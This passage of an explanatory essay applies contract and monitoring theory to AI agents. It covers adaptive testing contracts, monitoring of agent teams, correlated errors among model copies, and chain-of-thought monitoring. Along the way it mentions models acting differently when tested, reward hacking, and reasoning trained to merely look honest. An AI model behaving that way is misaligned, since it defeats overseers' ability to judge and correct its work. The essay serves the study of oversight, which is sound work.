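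The adaptive contract has a real advantage, but its size is uncertain. When Saig and colleagues resampled the questions, the adaptive contract was strictly better in about 90 percent of samples, and in most of those the gain was between 1.5 and 21 percent. It also remained better when they raised or lowered the cost of reviews by up to a factor of five. However, they assumed that a good answer is worth $2, and the models they used are now old.

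The second experiment uses success rates from a set of software repairs. The client runs two tests and can then run eight more. It wants the provider to use GPT-5, which succeeds 65 percent of the time at a cost of 140, instead of GPT-5 mini, which succeeds 59.8 percent of the time at a cost of 18. As the price of a test rises, the client's best policy changes from running the extra tests after two passes, to running them after two failures, to never running them. The table gives the average pay that these figures imply.

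| When the client runs eight more tests | How often this happens with GPT-5 | Average pay to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| After two passes | 42% | 216 |
| After two failures | 12% | 379 |
| Never | 0% | 797 |

More testing lowers the provider's pay because the two models are so similar that two tests barely distinguish them.

On these figures, the contract in the middle row strangely pays the provider only if the first two tests fail and the next eight all pass. The two failures are not good evidence of anything the client wants, but they are rare, so running the other eight tests only after them keeps the cost of testing down. The eight passes then provide the evidence. A provider that could influence the first two tests would want to fail them, so the contract is safe only under the paper's assumption that the provider only chooses a model.

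Saig and colleagues also let the client review at random. If the client can commit to any probability and promise any payment, it can halve the chance of a review and double the reward for passing one. The provider's incentives stay the same, and the client spends half as much on reviews on average. The client can repeat this step without limit, so there is no best contract, just as in Mirrlees's problem.

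They restore a best contract in two ways. The first is to require that a review can only lower the provider's pay. The second is to assume that the client can't commit to a probability of review, so a random review is believable only if the client is indifferent between reviewing and not. In their numerical example, always reviewing a particular first result costs the client 6.6 in total. Random reviews reduce this to 6.375 under the pay rule and to 6.315 without commitment, savings of only about 3 and 4 percent.

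### Monitoring a team

When several agents work on one job, each may hold back because she doubts that the others will work. Suppose two representatives prepare a bid together, and proper work costs each $2,000. The bid succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.4 if one does and 0.2 if neither does. A bonus of $5,000 for success is enough to motivate a representative who expects her colleague to work, because her effort adds 0.4 to the probability of success. If she expects her colleague to slack, her effort adds only 0.2, and she needs $10,000.

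If the manufacturer monitors one representative closely enough to ensure that she works, the other no longer has to guess whether her colleague will work, and $5,000 is enough to motivate her. *Monitoring Teams* isolates this benefit by studying a case where monitoring has no other value to the principal, and finds that more monitoring makes it cheaper to ensure that everyone works.

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks how many AI agents a designer should put on a job. The designer sees one measure for the whole team, with noise variance G(n)σ² for n agents, and pays each agent in proportion to it. If a unit of output is worth 1, the best rate for each agent is

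b = 1/(1 + rcG(n)σ²),

and the designer's profit is nb/(2c).

Suppose c is 1, rσ² is 0.01 and G(n) is n². The best team then has ten agents and a rate of 0.5, for a profit of 2.5. If the noise variance quadruples and the designer keeps all ten agents, the best rate drops to 0.2 and profit to 1. If the designer instead cuts the team to five, the best rate is 0.5 again and profit is 1.25.

Ray proves that the best rate stays the same as noise increases if and only if G is a power of n. For other forms of G, the rate falls, but by less than it would with a fixed team. The result for powers of n also holds if the designer adds a supervising agent that can spend resources to reduce the noise. Better supervision makes larger teams worthwhile. When G(n) is n², the designer should add a supervisor only if doing so more than doubles the size of the best team.

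Copies of the same model are a good example of agents with correlated errors. If all n copies make the same error, the team's total error is n times one copy's, and its variance is n² times as large. If their errors were independent, the variance would grow only in proportion to n, and adding another agent would always raise profit.

Ray assumes linear pay and, more importantly, risk-averse agents. He suggests that a low payoff could exhaust a software agent's budget and make it shut down, so a designer might build in some caution. But many AI agents have no such budget. If their risk aversion r is zero, noise does no harm in this model, so there is no reason within it to limit the team or pay for a supervisor.

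### What changes when an AI does the work

Software can record every file an AI agent opens and every message it sends, whereas a manager can't follow a representative on every visit. But somebody still has to judge whether the agent's steps were sensible. Rauba and colleagues point out that monitoring subordinate models works well only if the subordinates have no reason to distort what they reveal and the supervisor can verify their work with little effort. They argue that verification tends to take a lot of effort under delegation. A supervisor that checked every step would repeat much of the work it had delegated.

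Judging the work can easily cost more than doing it. In Saig and colleagues' question-answering experiment, each GPT-4o answer cost less than half a cent to produce, while a comparison cost 30 cents, about 64 times as much. If models become cheaper and human time does not, checking will make up an even larger share of the total cost.

The client can save money by having another model do the checking, but the two may make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two checkers have correlation ρ, the average of n checks has a noise variance of

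σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With σ² = 0.5 and independent errors, ten checks reduce the variance to 0.05. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten checks reduce it only to 0.275, and no number of checks can bring it below 0.25. In the earlier example with r = 2 and c = 1, this correlation lowers the best slope after ten checks from 0.91 to 0.65. When Saig and colleagues made their software tests correlated, extra tests were also worth less and the contract cost more. One check by a person or an unrelated model may therefore be worth more than several by copies of the same model.

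Shared faults also help the person checking. A fault found in one copy of a model probably exists in all of them, so a single discovery can lead to a correction in every copy. A mistake by one representative may be little evidence about her colleagues.

If a model behaves differently when it is tested, its test results are poor evidence about its ordinary work, and running more of the same tests doesn't help. A client can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of real jobs after the model has finished them. For jobs where a mistake could do irreversible damage, the client may need to check the work before acting on it.

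Random checks deter a provider because the provider can lose money. A deployed model loses nothing, so F is zero and no rate of checking satisfies p ≥ g/F. Checking the model's work is still useful, mainly because it catches mistakes. Suppose 5 percent of bids contain an error that would cost the manufacturer $2,000, and a check catches 80 percent of these errors. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $80.

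This changes how many jobs the client should check. Checking one bid in five protects all five if the threat of a penalty keeps the provider honest, but protects only the checked bid if the check just catches the model's errors. The manufacturer should check every bid when a check costs less than $80. When it costs more, the manufacturer should check only bids with a higher risk of error or more money at stake.

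### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers combine several checks. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists safety training, behavioural testing, code review by AI agents and chain-of-thought monitoring. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes while working on a task, and a monitor, often another model, reads it for signs of misconduct.

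This reasoning is an attractive source of evidence because the model has already produced it, so the developer pays only to read it. It can also reveal shortcuts that are not visible in the finished work. In Thaman's tests, a monitor that read the reasoning would have had direct evidence in most, but not all, reward-hacking episodes.

A developer that wants a model's reasoning to remain useful as evidence has a reason not to reward that reasoning in training, because the model may learn to write reasoning that only looks honest. This limits how far the informativeness principle applies, because the principle takes the link between behaviour and signal as given, and training on the reasoning can weaken that link.

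OpenAI did this by accident in some of the training of its recent models, where graders scored attempts in a way that also rewarded or penalised the written reasoning. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, assessed OpenAI's evidence that this had not made the reasoning harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with its analysis. An outside review is useful here because a developer has an obvious interest in finding that its own mistake did no harm, but Redwood depended partly on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

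OpenAI also measures how easily a monitor can detect misconduct from a model's reasoning. It includes the results in its published reports on several models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 thinking, and has released test data and code so other developers can make similar measurements. Some of the tests use private or restricted data, which limits how much outsiders can verify. OpenAI considers it an open question whether this monitoring can remain reliable. It is useful now partly because current models struggle to control what they write in their reasoning, so developers will have to repeat the measurements as models improve.
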